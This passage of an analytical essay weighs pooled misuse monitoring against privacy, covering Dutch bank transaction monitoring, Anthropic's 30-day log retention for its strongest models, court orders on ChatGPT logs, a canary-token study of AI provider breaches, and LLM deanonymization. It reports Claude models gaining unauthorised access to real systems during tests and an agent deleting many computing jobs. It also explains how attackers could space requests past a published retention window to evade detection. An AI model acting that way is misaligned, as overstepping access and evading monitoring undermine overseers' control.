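TMNL started with corporate customers. A bill that the Dutch government sent to parliament on 21 October 2022 would have let banks jointly monitor private individuals' payments of €100 or more as well. The Dutch data-protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, objected. In a paper for a parliamentary hearing on 26 January 2023, it called the plan a "bancair sleepnet" (banking dragnet) and compared it to frisking every payment as a precaution.

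The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens gave its reasons in a letter to the finance minister on 14 July 2023, *Nadere toelichting standpunten wetsvoorstel plan van aanpak witwassen*. The central database would have covered about 10 billion transactions a year from 35 million customers, without requiring any prior suspicion. (The Netherlands has only about 18 million people, so the customer figure presumably includes companies and counts people with accounts at several banks more than once.) Over time, the payments would have shown in detail how a person lives, including sensitive matters such as health, religion and political preference. The authority considered storage alone an interference with the right to data protection, even if nobody ever looked at the data.

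Its argument about pseudonymisation applies well beyond banking. It accepted that codes greatly reduce the risk of identification if the data leak. But they do nothing about the risks of the analysis itself, which is meant to single out customers and alert their banks. Pseudonymisation therefore does little to protect a customer whom TMNL wrongly flags.

The authority feared that people flagged by the system, rightly or wrongly, might find no bank willing to accept them. It also warned that the government could later use the system for other purposes, such as enforcing tax rules or sanctions.

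The letter also cites figures from a 2020 interview with the Dutch banking association's head of security. Banks made 68,000 reports of unusual transactions a year, and the financial intelligence unit considered 15,000 of them suspicious. Out of 10 billion transactions, that is about 1.5 in a million. Banks surely miss some laundering, and one report may cover several payments, so the true share could be much higher. But even at a hundred times that rate, more than 99.9% of the pooled payments would be innocent.

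In Privacy-Web's *AP waarschuwt voor bancair sleepnet*, the chairman of the banking association responds that transactions which look normal at one bank may indicate laundering when combined with the customer's transactions elsewhere, and that only joint monitoring can reveal such patterns. This is probably true of some schemes. The authority answered that nobody had done enough research on how much laundering passes through bank payments, or on how well the existing rules worked, to show that so large a measure was justified.

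The two sides disagreed about extending TMNL to nearly everyone, which its founders had hoped the bill would allow. Privacy-Web's *Dit betekent nieuwe Europese wet voor vooruitstrevende witwasaanpak Nederlandse banken* notes that TMNL was still monitoring only corporate customers at the time.

### How EU law ended TMNL

The Dutch parliament put the bill on hold on 6 September 2023 by declaring it controversial, which left the decision to a new government. Meanwhile the EU was negotiating an anti-money-laundering regulation that would apply directly in every member state. The Netherlands wanted each country to decide whether to allow joint monitoring. The European Parliament refused, and the negotiators agreed on one rule for the whole EU, as the finance minister explained in a letter of 13 February 2024 (Tweede Kamer, *Bestrijden witwassen en terrorismefinanciering*, 2024).

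The Dutch government compared that rule with its own bill in *Verschillen en overeenkomsten bepaling over gezamenlijke transactiemonitoring uit het AML-pakket*.

| | Dutch bill | EU regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Who may pool data | Banks in the Netherlands | All firms with anti-money-laundering duties, across sectors and countries |
| Whose data | All customers, except private payments under €100 | Higher-risk customers, and those about whom a firm needs more information to judge the risk |
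| Check before starting | No formal role for a supervisor | Supervisors verify the safeguards, where appropriate with the data-protection authority |
| Acting on an alert | Each bank must make its own assessment | Each firm must make its own assessment and may not rely on the pooled information alone |

The EU regulation therefore allows more kinds of firms to pool data, but about far fewer people. This limit answers much of the objection about mass surveillance, but it also removes some of the benefit the banks had hoped for. If each part of a scheme looks normal to the bank that sees it, no bank may consider any of the customers involved high-risk. Including customers whose risk is still unclear helps a little, but a bank must first have some doubt about a customer.

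AI companies would face the same choice. If they pooled data only on accounts that at least one of them already suspected, they would leave out nearly all their users, but they could miss an operation as thinly spread as the one OpenAI found in July.

The regulation did not ban TMNL outright. On 16 April 2024, the finance minister told a member of parliament that TMNL could continue if it met all the EU conditions (Van der Lee and Van Weyenberg, 2024, *Vragen van het lid Van der Lee (GroenLinks-PvdA)*). In another letter in the Tweede Kamer file, he told parliament the same day that he preferred to drop joint monitoring from the Dutch bill because the provision could not remain in its current form once the EU rules applied.

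The banks decided in July 2024 to wind TMNL down because they considered its model incompatible with the regulation (O'Donoghue, 2024, *Shock as Dutch banks' AML coalition, TMNL winds down operations*). The rules do not apply until July 2027, so the banks stopped about three years before they had to. They said they would explore a model that could operate under the new law, and the *Position Paper NextGen Poortwachters* from their association, the NVB, welcomes the possibilities that the regulation offers.

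The Dutch data-protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, is still asking for evidence that such measures work. *AP uitvoering anti witwaswet alleen verantwoord bij aantoonbare effectiviteit en privacybescherming* (2026), its statement of 15 January on the Dutch bill to implement the EU rules, calls for a mandatory evaluation. The authority might want this written into national law because the European Commission will not evaluate the regulation until eight years after it takes effect.

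## Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for its strongest models

An AI company can also detect more misuse on its own by keeping more of its customers' activity. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, it required all users of these models, including businesses with zero data retention (ZDR) agreements, to let it keep their prompts and the models' outputs for 30 days. Keeping logs for a month is normal in computer security, but a law firm or bank can break a promise to a client by letting a vendor hold a copy, even if nobody reads it.

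### The June announcement

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public with classifiers that pass most requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to an older model. It gave Mythos 5, which lacks some of these safeguards, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. The retention rule covers all traffic on both models and on any future model of similar or greater capability.

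Anthropic gave two reasons for the rule. Stored conversations would help it find new jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards) and attacks that run across many requests. They would also help it identify harmless requests that the classifiers had blocked by mistake.

The first reason fits with how Anthropic describes its classifiers. The company thinks it probably can't prevent every universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on nearly any forbidden request. So it tries to make jailbreaks slow and difficult enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale. An attacker who has to try for days will make a series of failed attempts, which Anthropic can trace only if it has kept records of them.

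People on ordinary Claude plans saw no change, because Anthropic already stored their conversations. The rule affected businesses with zero data retention (ZDR), whether they bought access from Anthropic or through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The technology analyst firm Forrester points out in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) that the rule overrode agreements these businesses had already negotiated, with no way to opt out. They could avoid it by staying on older Claude models, where their existing terms still applied.

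Businesses had to turn on retention themselves before they could use the new models. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, requires customers to choose a setting under which it retains their data and shares it with the model's provider. Customers who buy directly from Anthropic turn on retention for a workspace, a separate area within their account. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, ZDR is not available in any workspace with access to these models. A team that adds Fable 5 to its workspace therefore seems to lose ZDR for its older models too, unless it sets up a second workspace.

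Three days after the launch, Anthropic withdrew both models for reasons involving the US government. It restored Fable 5 on 1 July with the retention rule still in force. In *If You Work in Law, Healthcare, or Finance, Read This*, Lutkus (2026) warned professionals in those fields about this.

### The promised limits and their exceptions

Anthropic promised not to train new models on the stored data or use it for anything except safety. It also promised to log all human access and to delete the data after 30 days "in almost all cases". By default, none of its staff can read the conversations, but a small set of approved reviewers can open them in certain circumstances, such as when an automated system flags possible harm. Anthropic says these reviewers cannot suppress or alter the record of their access.

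These restrictions are useful, especially against a curious employee, but there are still several ways for data to be kept longer or reach more people than the phrase "30-day retention" suggests.

The 30 days is a minimum. *Covered Models* says Anthropic keeps the data for "at least 30 days" and then deletes it automatically, unless the law requires keeping it or it is "subject to a safety investigation". Anthropic's support page on retention originally had a similar exception, according to a quotation on Hacker News. The page now exempts from deletion any data that "automated trust and safety systems" have flagged. That could cover far more conversations, because a classifier can flag a harmless one without anyone opening an investigation.

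*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic's general policy also lets it keep flagged content for up to two years. APIYI, a company that resells access to AI models, tells its users that Anthropic may review flagged traffic from several accounts together if it concerns the same prohibited activity. An attack spread across several accounts would be hard to investigate without linking them in this way.

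Customers have also had conflicting information about where the data is, which is a problem for businesses that have to tell their clients who holds their documents. Amazon warned in its launch announcement, quoted in the same forum thread, that the data would leave AWS's "data and security boundary". Anthropic now says on its support page that data from customers who use Amazon's model service, Bedrock, stays in AWS.

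### What businesses owe other people

Lawyers, hospitals and banks mostly handle other people's information. Their duties differ, and so does the harm a stored copy could do.

| Material | What the business owes | Why a vendor's copy matters |
|---|---|---|
| Privileged legal material | A lawyer must keep a client's communications confidential, and courts generally cannot force their disclosure | Careless disclosure to outsiders can weaken that protection |
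| Patient records | US health-privacy law (HIPAA) generally requires a hospital to sign a special contract with any company that stores identifiable records for it | The requirement applies even if the company never opens the records |
| Non-public financial information | A bank must limit who knows about, say, an unannounced merger, because they could trade on it | People at one more company could learn of the deal |
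| Source code | A contractor often promises to protect a client's code, and the law protects trade secrets only if their owner takes reasonable care | The code can leak from one more place |
| Any client data covered by a contract | Many firms promise to name every company that holds the client's data | An unnamed company puts the firm in breach |

A vendor's copy does not automatically breach any of these duties. Law firms can keep privileged letters with email providers, and hospitals can keep records in the cloud, because they have checked those vendors, signed the right contracts and told their clients. Many had presumably checked Anthropic expecting it to store nothing, and the June rule meant they had to start again. Anthropic later acknowledged that this is a lot of work. Its customers explained that adding a "trusted data vendor" means notifying all of their own customers and updating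 contracts.

A hypothetical law firm is advising a manufacturer on buying a rival. Its contract with the manufacturer names the two companies that may store the manufacturer's documents and requires written consent before the firm adds a third. Other software may process the documents as long as it keeps no copy, so the firm's lawyers have been using Claude with zero data retention (ZDR).

On Monday the firm enables Fable 5, and a lawyer pastes in the draft purchase agreement. Once Anthropic stores the draft, the firm has broken its contract, because Anthropic is not on the list of companies allowed to hold it. This is a breach even if nobody at Anthropic reads the draft and Anthropic deletes it in July. The contract gave the manufacturer the right to decide who could hold its papers, and the firm made that decision without asking.

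On Friday the purchase falls through, and the manufacturer tells the firm to destroy every copy within a week. The firm can delete its own files, but Anthropic is due to keep its copy for more than three weeks, or longer if a classifier has flagged it. The firm therefore cannot honestly certify that all the copies are gone. It has broken its promise even if nobody ever steals the document from Anthropic or obtains it through a court, though either would do much more harm.

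The firm might not know that retention is on. Forrester warns that any software supplier can switch to a Mythos-class model overnight. If the supplier of the firm's contract-review tool did this, the supplier would turn retention on, and the manufacturer's papers would reach Anthropic without anyone at the firm choosing Fable 5.

### How customers reacted

The best-known refusal was Microsoft's, although the evidence for it comes from unnamed sources. The day after the launch, The Verge's *Microsoft restricts Claude Fable for employees over data retention concerns* reported that employees could not select Fable 5 in Microsoft's internal versions of its programming assistant, GitHub Copilot. They could still use all the other Claude models, which ran under ZDR. TechRadar's *Microsoft limits employee use of Claude Fable 5 over data retention concerns* adds that Microsoft's legal and compliance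 teams were reviewing how Anthropic handled the data.

Microsoft was meanwhile offering Fable 5 to its own customers through Copilot and its cloud service. This is less contradictory than it looks, because a customer who turns on retention accepts the risk for its own data, whereas Microsoft would have been accepting it for unreleased code and whatever its employees paste into a programming assistant. Anthropic also competes with Microsoft in some products, which may have made the lawyers more careful.

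The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on secret puzzles, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*. The foundation's private questions are useful only as long as AI developers have not seen them, and the rule would have left a copy with Anthropic. Anthropic's promise not to train on the data would have helped, but the foundation would have had to trust Anthropic to keep it.

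The same article says that many businesses declined to use Fable 5, without giving a number. Anthropic says only that many customers, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to use models with data retention. Neither statement shows how much business Anthropic lost or how many customers turned retention on.

In a risk report published in mid-August, which Axios quotes, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular with customers used to zero retention and would "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow. It still considered the rule essential for preventing sophisticated attacks that span several requests. Companies do not usually volunteer that a policy may cost them money, so this is fairly good evidence that Anthropic believed its argument, though not that the argument is right.

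### The case for keeping logs

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog rud.is, argues that without the AI framing, Anthropic's case for the rule is the standard one for keeping logs in any security program, because a system that looks at single events misses campaigns. The post describes the danger from stolen customer keys as a more persuasive part of Anthropic's case. Anthropic reports cases in which someone used a stolen key or account against the customer it belonged to, and says it discovered several of them only by comparing requests from different times.

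Retention can therefore benefit some of the customers who object to it. But Anthropic was asking for a copy of the full text, whereas ordinary security logs mostly record events such as logins and connections, and a company normally keeps them itself.

Anthropic's own mistakes show how missing records hinder an investigation. According to the blog, an employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log gave an agent an open-ended task. The agent started other agents, and one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs. Anthropic believes this agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this.

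Records also help Anthropic learn how attackers behave. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for breaking its rules on hacking. It concluded that how well attackers coordinate their work is now a better sign of how dangerous they are than their technical skill, and it updated its classifiers as a result. This research would have been very difficult without stored conversations. But because the study covered only banned accounts, it supports keeping those accounts' records more strongly than it supports keeping everyone's.

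Storing activity also doesn't mean examining it. Anthropic's automated monitors check only a sample of its internal traffic. According to the blog, the cyber incidents behind a raised risk rating all happened in a category where that sample was only 0.2%. Customers' traffic may get much closer attention. If it doesn't, customers lose just as much privacy from retention, but Anthropic gets only part of the benefit.

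### What a 30-day window can catch

How long a provider needs to keep data depends on what the data is for. To catch an attack in progress, the provider needs a log long enough to span the gaps between the attack's requests. Investigating an attack afterwards can require a much longer log, because people may not suspect anything until months later.

Suppose an attacker splits a task into six requests and sends them at regular intervals. The table gives the largest number of these requests that would be in the log at the same time.

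| Time between requests | 7-day log | 30-day log | 90-day log |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few minutes | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 days | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 12 days | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 40 days | 1 | 1 | 3 |

If customers use the model at a steady rate, the amount of private material stored grows in proportion to the retention period, so a 30-day log holds more than four times as much as a 7-day log, and a 90-day log holds three times as much as a 30-day log. The longer period improves detection only if attackers spread their work over it. If nearly all of them finish within a week, keeping the other 23 days of logs exposes a great deal of innocent activity and catches almost no additional misuse.

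The little public evidence is mixed. Sholto Douglas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, wrote in August that unusual activity is much easier to detect "over hours or days of behaviour", according to the technology news site The Stack. That would justify keeping data for a week at least as well as for a month. But Anthropic reasons, as rud.is summarises it, that meaningful help with a biological weapon would take repeated interaction over weeks. A 7-day log could miss much of that interaction.

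A theft in April 2026 also supports keeping logs for more than a week. The blog reports that contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic obtained a key that gave them access to an unreleased model for about two weeks. By the time Anthropic found out, a seven-day log would have lost roughly the first half of that activity, while a 30-day log would have covered all of it.

But Anthropic has taken much longer than a month to discover other problems. In July it disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. The earliest incident happened in April and went unnoticed for roughly three months, according to a letter from the office of US Rep. Casar. Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing old transcripts. Under a strict 30-day limit, it would have deleted the April transcripts before the review began.

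In a longer lapse, which rud.is also describes, Anthropic left its biological-weapons classifiers off from May 2025 to April 2026 for contractors who rated its models' answers. The contractors had about 133 million exchanges with the models in that time. The same error stopped the system from recording what the classifiers would have flagged, so Anthropic had to review the stored transcripts. Apart from authorised testing, Anthropic flagged 62 transcripts, and it found no evidence of worrying misuse. A 30-day log would have covered only the last of the eleven months.

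Neither case involved customers' data, and Anthropic can reasonably keep its own test records longer than a law firm's documents. Still, the cases suggest that 30 days is too short for the kind of slow discovery Anthropic has had to make at least twice, even though it may be longer than a live detector needs for fast attacks.

Because the limit is published, attackers also know how long to wait. Someone who leaves 31 days between requests will never have two of them in the log together, unless a classifier flags one and Anthropic keeps it. But six requests at that pace would take more than five months, and many criminals would not wait that long, though a government's hackers might.

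In its launch post, support pages and September announcement, Anthropic does not say why it chose 30 days over 7 or 90. In the announcement, it refers only to "a meaningful period of time". Forrester notes that the figure matches a 30-day period in a White House executive order on sharing new models with the government before release. The match may be a coincidence, since the order concerns models rather than customers' conversations. A simpler explanation is that providers already usually kept abuse logs for about a month, and Anthropic extended this practice to customers who had been exempt.

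Anthropic also has not pointed to an attack on these models that the rule caught. In a threat report covering December 2025 to August 2026, Anthropic (2026) says that every case involved its Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models, and that it found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos. It credits the newer models' safeguards, which may be right, but attackers may also have preferred models with weaker safeguards, or Anthropic may have missed malicious activity. The rule had been in force for less than three months by the end of the period covered, and the models were offline for part of that time.

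Anthropic could test the 30-day period on attacks it already knows about. It could run its detectors on the records of those attacks with only the last 7, 30 or 90 days visible, and publish how many attacks they caught and how many innocent accounts they flagged in each case. No customer's text would have to leave the company. The results would make shorter windows look somewhat better than they are, because very slow attacks are the least likely to be known, but they would still be better evidence than customers have now.

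### ZDR returns for some customers

Anthropic partly reversed the rule in September 2026, less than three months after introducing it. It announced that businesses that could not accept the rule will be able to keep the monitoring records in their own cloud accounts instead. Until that system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, with zero data retention (ZDR).

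CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* attributes the change to pressure from businesses, and notes that a month earlier OpenAI had announced a way to monitor its strongest models without giving up ZDR. As Anthropic had feared, competitors had not followed its rule. The headline overstates the change, because the 30-day rule remains the default and the exception is narrow.

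According to a later version of Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the exception covers eligible customers' internal business applications for a limited time. The page lists only Fable models, so Mythos appears to remain excluded from the exception. A law firm could qualify for its lawyers' own work, but a company that builds a product on Claude can extend zero data retention to its business customers only if it has agreed terms with Anthropic. Classifiers still check every request as it arrives, and Anthropic can withdraw the exception, including in response to misuse.

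The exception is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement in August that retention was essential. Anthropic could defend it on the grounds that large, well-known companies are unlikely to attack anyone, but their keys can be stolen. Until the new system arrives, a thief with one of those keys can use a very capable model under the same ZDR protection as the company.

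## What happened to stored chat logs: a court order and provider breaches

Outsiders can obtain stored conversations for reasons unrelated to catching misuse. In 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to keep conversations that its users had deleted, and later to give 20 million conversations to news organisations that were suing it. In 2026 security researchers found signs of break-ins at at least three companies that run AI models for others. Removing names from the records only partly protects users, because language models can identify some people from what they wrote.

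### The order to keep deleted chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023. One of its accusations, Willison notes in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*, is that OpenAI's models can reproduce Times articles word for word. The Times and other news organisations wanted to search ChatGPT's answers for evidence and worried that OpenAI was deleting it. Someone who had used ChatGPT to get round a newspaper's paywall might well delete the conversation afterwards.

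On 13 May 2025 the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, ordered OpenAI to stop deleting output logs. TechRound quotes a later court document describing OpenAI's duty to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". According to Willison, this included temporary chats and outputs served to paying API customers, which OpenAI had previously kept for 30 days. Customers with zero data retention (ZDR) were exempt because OpenAI had no logs of theirs to preserve.

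In a brief of 3 June, OpenAI (2025) asked the district judge, Sidney Stein, to overrule Wang. The company said the order forced it to abandon "long-standing privacy norms". Gülen (2025) reports in *NYT lawsuit forces OpenAI to keep 20M ChatGPT chats* that the company also argued that the order was hard to carry out and conflicted with European data-protection law. Stein upheld the order on 26 June. According to *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court*, he pointed out that OpenAI's own user agreement allowed it to keep data for legal proceedings. Presumably few users have read that clause, but the clause makes it hard to argue that the order broke OpenAI's agreement with them.

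The two sides agreed to end the arrangement that autumn, and Wang signed the agreement on 9 October. MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) describes its terms. OpenAI could resume deleting conversations from 26 September, except those of accounts the two sides had agreed on. But it had to keep what it had already preserved, unless the data came from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK.

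If an American deleted a chat on 20 May 2025, OpenAI would normally have erased it by about 19 June. Under the October agreement, the company still had to keep it, even though the user had no part in the lawsuit.

The order lasted 136 days. If customers used a service at a steady rate, a log that normally holds the last 30 days of activity would have grown to hold 166 days' worth by the end, about five and a half times its usual size.

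### Why a short retention period did not help

Lawyers call this kind of duty a legal hold. A company involved in a lawsuit has to keep material that might be evidence, even if it would normally delete it. This applies even if the company collected the material for another purpose and the people in it did nothing relevant to the case. OpenAI used its 30-day API logs to investigate abuse, so the order turned safety records into possible evidence in a copyright case.

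A short retention period limits how much data a company has when a court order arrives, but it doesn't protect later conversations, because the order stops the deletion. Whether a company normally deletes chats after 7 days or 90, it would have to keep everything its users wrote from then on. Anthropic's 30-day rule has the same weakness because it makes an exception for legal requirements.

ZDR gave much better protection in this case. It might not always do so, because a court could conceivably order a company to start recording, though that would be a bigger step than ordering it to stop deleting.

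### The order to hand over 20 million conversations

The news organisations needed a second order to get access to the stored conversations. In July 2025 they asked for a sample of 120 million logs, and they later accepted OpenAI's counter-offer of 20 million, according to The AI Report's *Federal Judge Orders OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*. OpenAI said it would need about 12 weeks to anonymise them.

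OpenAI then objected to handing over the whole sample. It proposed to search the 20 million conversations itself and produce only those that involved the news organisations' work. Wang rejected this, and on 12 November OpenAI asked her to reconsider. In its letter, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Balks at Order to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025), OpenAI said it knew of no other court that had ordered "wholesale production of personal information at this scale".

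The Decoder's *OpenAI ordered to turn over 20 million ChatGPT chats* (2025) reports OpenAI's best argument, that 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with the case. If that is right, about 2,000 conversations were relevant, and the opposing side's lawyers would receive the other 19,998,000 for no purpose.

But the news organisations had some reason to want the irrelevant chat logs too. A sample that contains only matches cannot show how often ChatGPT reproduces articles. OpenAI's plan would also have let it, as the defendant, choose the search used to select the evidence its opponents saw. An independent expert could have run the search and counted the results, which would have met both concerns while exposing far fewer people.

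The court did not require anything that narrow. According to The AI Report, Wang said that no case law obliges a court to order the least burdensome form of disclosure. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026) reports that Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026. He found that she had given privacy enough weight, and noted that users had submitted their conversations voluntarily and that nobody disputed OpenAI's ownership of the logs.

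ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* quotes Stein as calling Wang's rulings "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law". Under that lenient test, he did not have to decide whether he would have ruled the same way.

The reasoning about voluntary submission raises a privacy concern for misuse monitoring. By that reasoning, everyone who types a prompt submits it voluntarily, including a doctor who describes a patient, even though the patient did not volunteer anything.

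### Dragos's bait prompts

Thieves can also steal chat logs, and the people whose data they take may never find out. HD Moore, chief research officer of Dragos, an American company that secures industrial systems, looked for such thefts by sending AI services information that a thief would want to use. In *Three breaches, endless leaks*, Moore (2026) reports that his team sent about two million prompts containing canary tokens, which are hidden markers that trigger an alert when someone uses them.

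The canaries included web addresses, passwords and AWS access keys. Anyone could try the keys, but they led to empty accounts that Dragos controlled. The team put each secret in one request to one provider, according to UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*. If anyone later used a key, the researchers knew that someone had seen that prompt and which provider it had been sent to.

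The test ran from July to November 2026 and focused on the companies that relay and process AI requests, which most users never see. A business may send its requests to a router, a company that offers many models through one connection. The router passes each request, sometimes through a reseller, to an inference provider, which runs the model on its own computers. Every company along the way can read the whole prompt and answer. McDaniel (2026), in *Dragos Canary Study*, says the researchers traced about 2,000 such routes, several hundred of which ran through a system that nobody could identify.

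At least three providers showed signs of a break-in, and none knew until Dragos told them. In the largest case, attackers took a couple of hundred AWS keys and used them to send Amazon tens of thousands of requests, as Cybernews reports in *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof*. They tried some of the keys within hours. The researchers think the attackers almost certainly copied real customers' prompts too, because the provider was processing those prompts alongside the bait.

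At the other two providers, some of the stolen requests carried a ZDR flag. Those providers may still have kept their promise not to store these requests, because an intruder can read prompts as they enter a provider's systems. In at least one theft, the provider had rejected some of the stolen requests before they reached a model, which Moore takes as a sign that someone was copying data as it came in.

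Dragos also found prompts leaking without a break-in. In one marketplace, where the cheapest seller gets the request, sellers could read and keep customers' prompts by turning on an ordinary logging feature. The systems of one Chinese AI developer opened the web addresses in more than half of the prompts sent to its models. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) reports that they did this for about two-thirds of the requests that the researchers had marked ZDR or "no data collection".

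### What the companies disclosed

OpenRouter, a large router, removed three providers after the report. In *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), OpenRouter says it also withdrew ZDR status from 125 endpoints (each is one provider's connection for one model), some of them as a precaution. It found no breach of its own systems.

ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* names the three removed providers as Together AI, Phala and Novita. OpenRouter links to notices from all three but has not said which providers it removed, and Dragos has not named the providers it found had been breached. The notices describe different ways of losing data. MiniMax, whose models Novita offers, also published a notice.

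| Company | What it disclosed | Would storing less have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Together AI | An outsider downloaded stored samples of prompts from June and July | Yes |
| Phala | An intruder got into a server that was processing requests on 21 and 22 October, and possibly until 8 November | Probably not, if the intruder read requests as they arrived |
| Novita | A routing mistake sent some requests on to MiniMax between 28 May and 11 November | Not with the misrouting itself |
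| MiniMax | Its security monitoring copied web addresses out of some requests, logged them and opened some of them | Yes, for the logged addresses |

Together AI's case is the clearest warning for a provider that keeps a safety log. An AI coding agent exposed a login credential on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and an outsider used it to reach stored samples.

A log also makes a short break-in more harmful. An intruder who has access for two days can copy two days of prompts if the provider stores nothing. If the provider keeps a 30-day log and the intruder reaches it, the intruder can copy 32 days of prompts, or sixteen times as many at a steady rate of use. Most of those prompts would come from people who had finished their work before the break-in.

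MiniMax's case shows that monitoring can itself expose data. Its security system recorded web addresses from requests that customers had marked for no retention, and a private link can open a shared document for anyone who has it. MiniMax says it has deleted the recorded addresses and turned off the mechanism on the forwarding routes it has confirmed. It found no sign that anything else in the requests it checked had reached third parties.

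### What Dragos's result leaves open

A canary shows that someone has seen a prompt, but not why. The researchers warn that a provider whose log was stolen looks exactly like one that sold its log (quoted in 林, 2026, *測試逾 200 萬個提示詞 資安業者揭 3 家 AI 推理商遭駭洩漏金鑰*).

The test probably also missed some thefts, because it detected only thieves who tried the AWS keys, such as criminals who wanted cloud accounts. A rival who wants a company's source code may read the prompt without trying the keys. The count of three is therefore a minimum for the providers Dragos tested, and it cannot be turned into a breach rate for the industry.

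The result provides little evidence about the security of safety logs at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Dragos describes the breached companies as hosting providers, and Moore advises customers who cannot run a model themselves to deal directly with a major provider. His advice suggests he considers the largest companies safer, which is plausible because they have more money for security and fewer companies sit between them and the customer. But the research did not establish that their logs are secure. The researchers also saw large US providers come back to open web addresses after a request. This could have an innocent explanation, such as a safety scan, but it shows that the providers still had the addresses after answering.

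### Identifying people from their words

Under OpenAI's plan to anonymise the 20 million conversations, a reader of the logs would not see a name or email address at the top of each one, but the rest of the text can still indicate who wrote it.

Several research teams tested this in 2026 on the same 1,250 interviews about working with AI, which Anthropic had published in December 2025. In *AgentDoxx* (2026), a language model with web search received each anonymised transcript and tried to identify the speaker. On the first pass, the model named a candidate with high or very high confidence for 124 of the 1,250 transcripts, or 9.9%.

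That is the share of confident guesses, some of which were wrong or useless. In 60 cases the search apparently led back to the published dataset instead of to a person, and a second attempt led to a person in only 11 of them. If the 60 were among the 124, about 75 candidates remained for further checks, or 6% of the interviews. The true success rate should be lower still, because those checks were meant to remove false matches.

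Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, also identified some of the interviewees, as well as users of the forum Hacker News. They report that their system did so "at high precision" and matched what would take a dedicated human investigator hours. The savings in time and effort may matter more than the change in skill, because few people would spend an afternoon identifying one stranger in a stolen log, while a program can try to identify everyone in it.

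Neither result shows how often people could be identified from ordinary chats. The interviewers asked people about their work, and someone who describes an unusual research project is fairly easy to find. Many chats are about recipes or spreadsheets and would identify nobody. But people also paste CVs and signed letters into chats, which they would not do in an interview.

### Why a linked history is easier to identify

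The interviews were single conversations. A linked history gives an investigator more evidence of who the user is, because each session can rule out people the others don't.

Suppose a city has 1,000,000 adults. One in 100 is a nurse, one in 50 speaks Portuguese at home and one in 200 keeps bees. A chat that reveals only the job leaves 10,000 possible writers, the chat about language leaves 20,000, and the chat about bees leaves 5,000. If the three traits are unrelated, the expected number of people with all of them is

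1,000,000 × 1/100 × 1/50 × 1/200 = 1.

The three chats are harmless separately, but together they may identify one person. Real traits often overlap (many nurses in the city might have moved there from Portugal), so combining them usually rules out fewer people than in this example.

Linking a user's conversations also lets one identifying detail expose all of them. Suppose that 1% of conversations contain something that directly identifies the user, such as a signature in a pasted email, and that this chance is the same for everyone. If a user has 200 conversations over 40 weeks and the provider stores them unlinked, about two can be tied to the user's name. If all 200 carry the same code, one identifying conversation exposes the other 199, and the chance of at least one such conversation is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%.

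OpenAI drew the 20 million ChatGPT conversations at random from a much larger collection, so the sample should contain only a few conversations from most users. Complete user histories totaling the same number of conversations would be far more revealing.

### Storing less or linking less

The more chat logs a provider stores, the more a thief or a court can take. If a prompt contains a working password or a company's source code, a thief can use that password or code without knowing anything else about the customer. Removing passwords before storage reduces this danger, and so does deleting logs sooner.

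Linking mainly affects what the records reveal about a person. If each conversation has the same 1% chance of revealing its user's name, a log of a million conversations from a million people would tie about 10,000 conversations to a name. A log of the same size with 200 linked conversations from each of 5,000 people would tie about 866,000 to a name.

A provider could therefore keep the text for a while but regularly change each user's code and delete the record of which codes belong to the same user. The table continues the example of a user with five conversations a week.

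| How long records share a code | Conversations under one code | Share that can be tied to a name |
|---|---|---|
| One conversation | 1 | 1% |
| One week | 5 | 5% |
| 30 days | About 21 | 19% |
| 40 weeks | 200 | 87% |

A 30-day deletion rule has the same effect as the third row if the log never holds more than a month of anyone's history. Short retention therefore has a benefit besides reducing the volume of stored data, but a legal hold would remove that benefit by letting the histories grow.

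Changing the code also weakens detection. If the code changes every week, a detector that follows accounts could not connect two requests sent 12 days apart, even if the log still held the text of both. It could look for similar content instead, as some research detectors do, but the provider would then be rebuilding the links it meant to break. An outsider with the log could try to rebuild them too. Lermen and colleagues designed their system to match people across two databases of pseudonymous text, and matching one person's conversations from two different weeks, each under a different code, is much the same task.

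## European data-protection law applied to a pooled activity log

A provider with users in the EU has to follow the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, even if it is American. Courts have settled some of the questions a misuse log raises, but mostly in cases about banks and credit agencies. Testing an imaginary log against each GDPR duty shows where the difficulties are.

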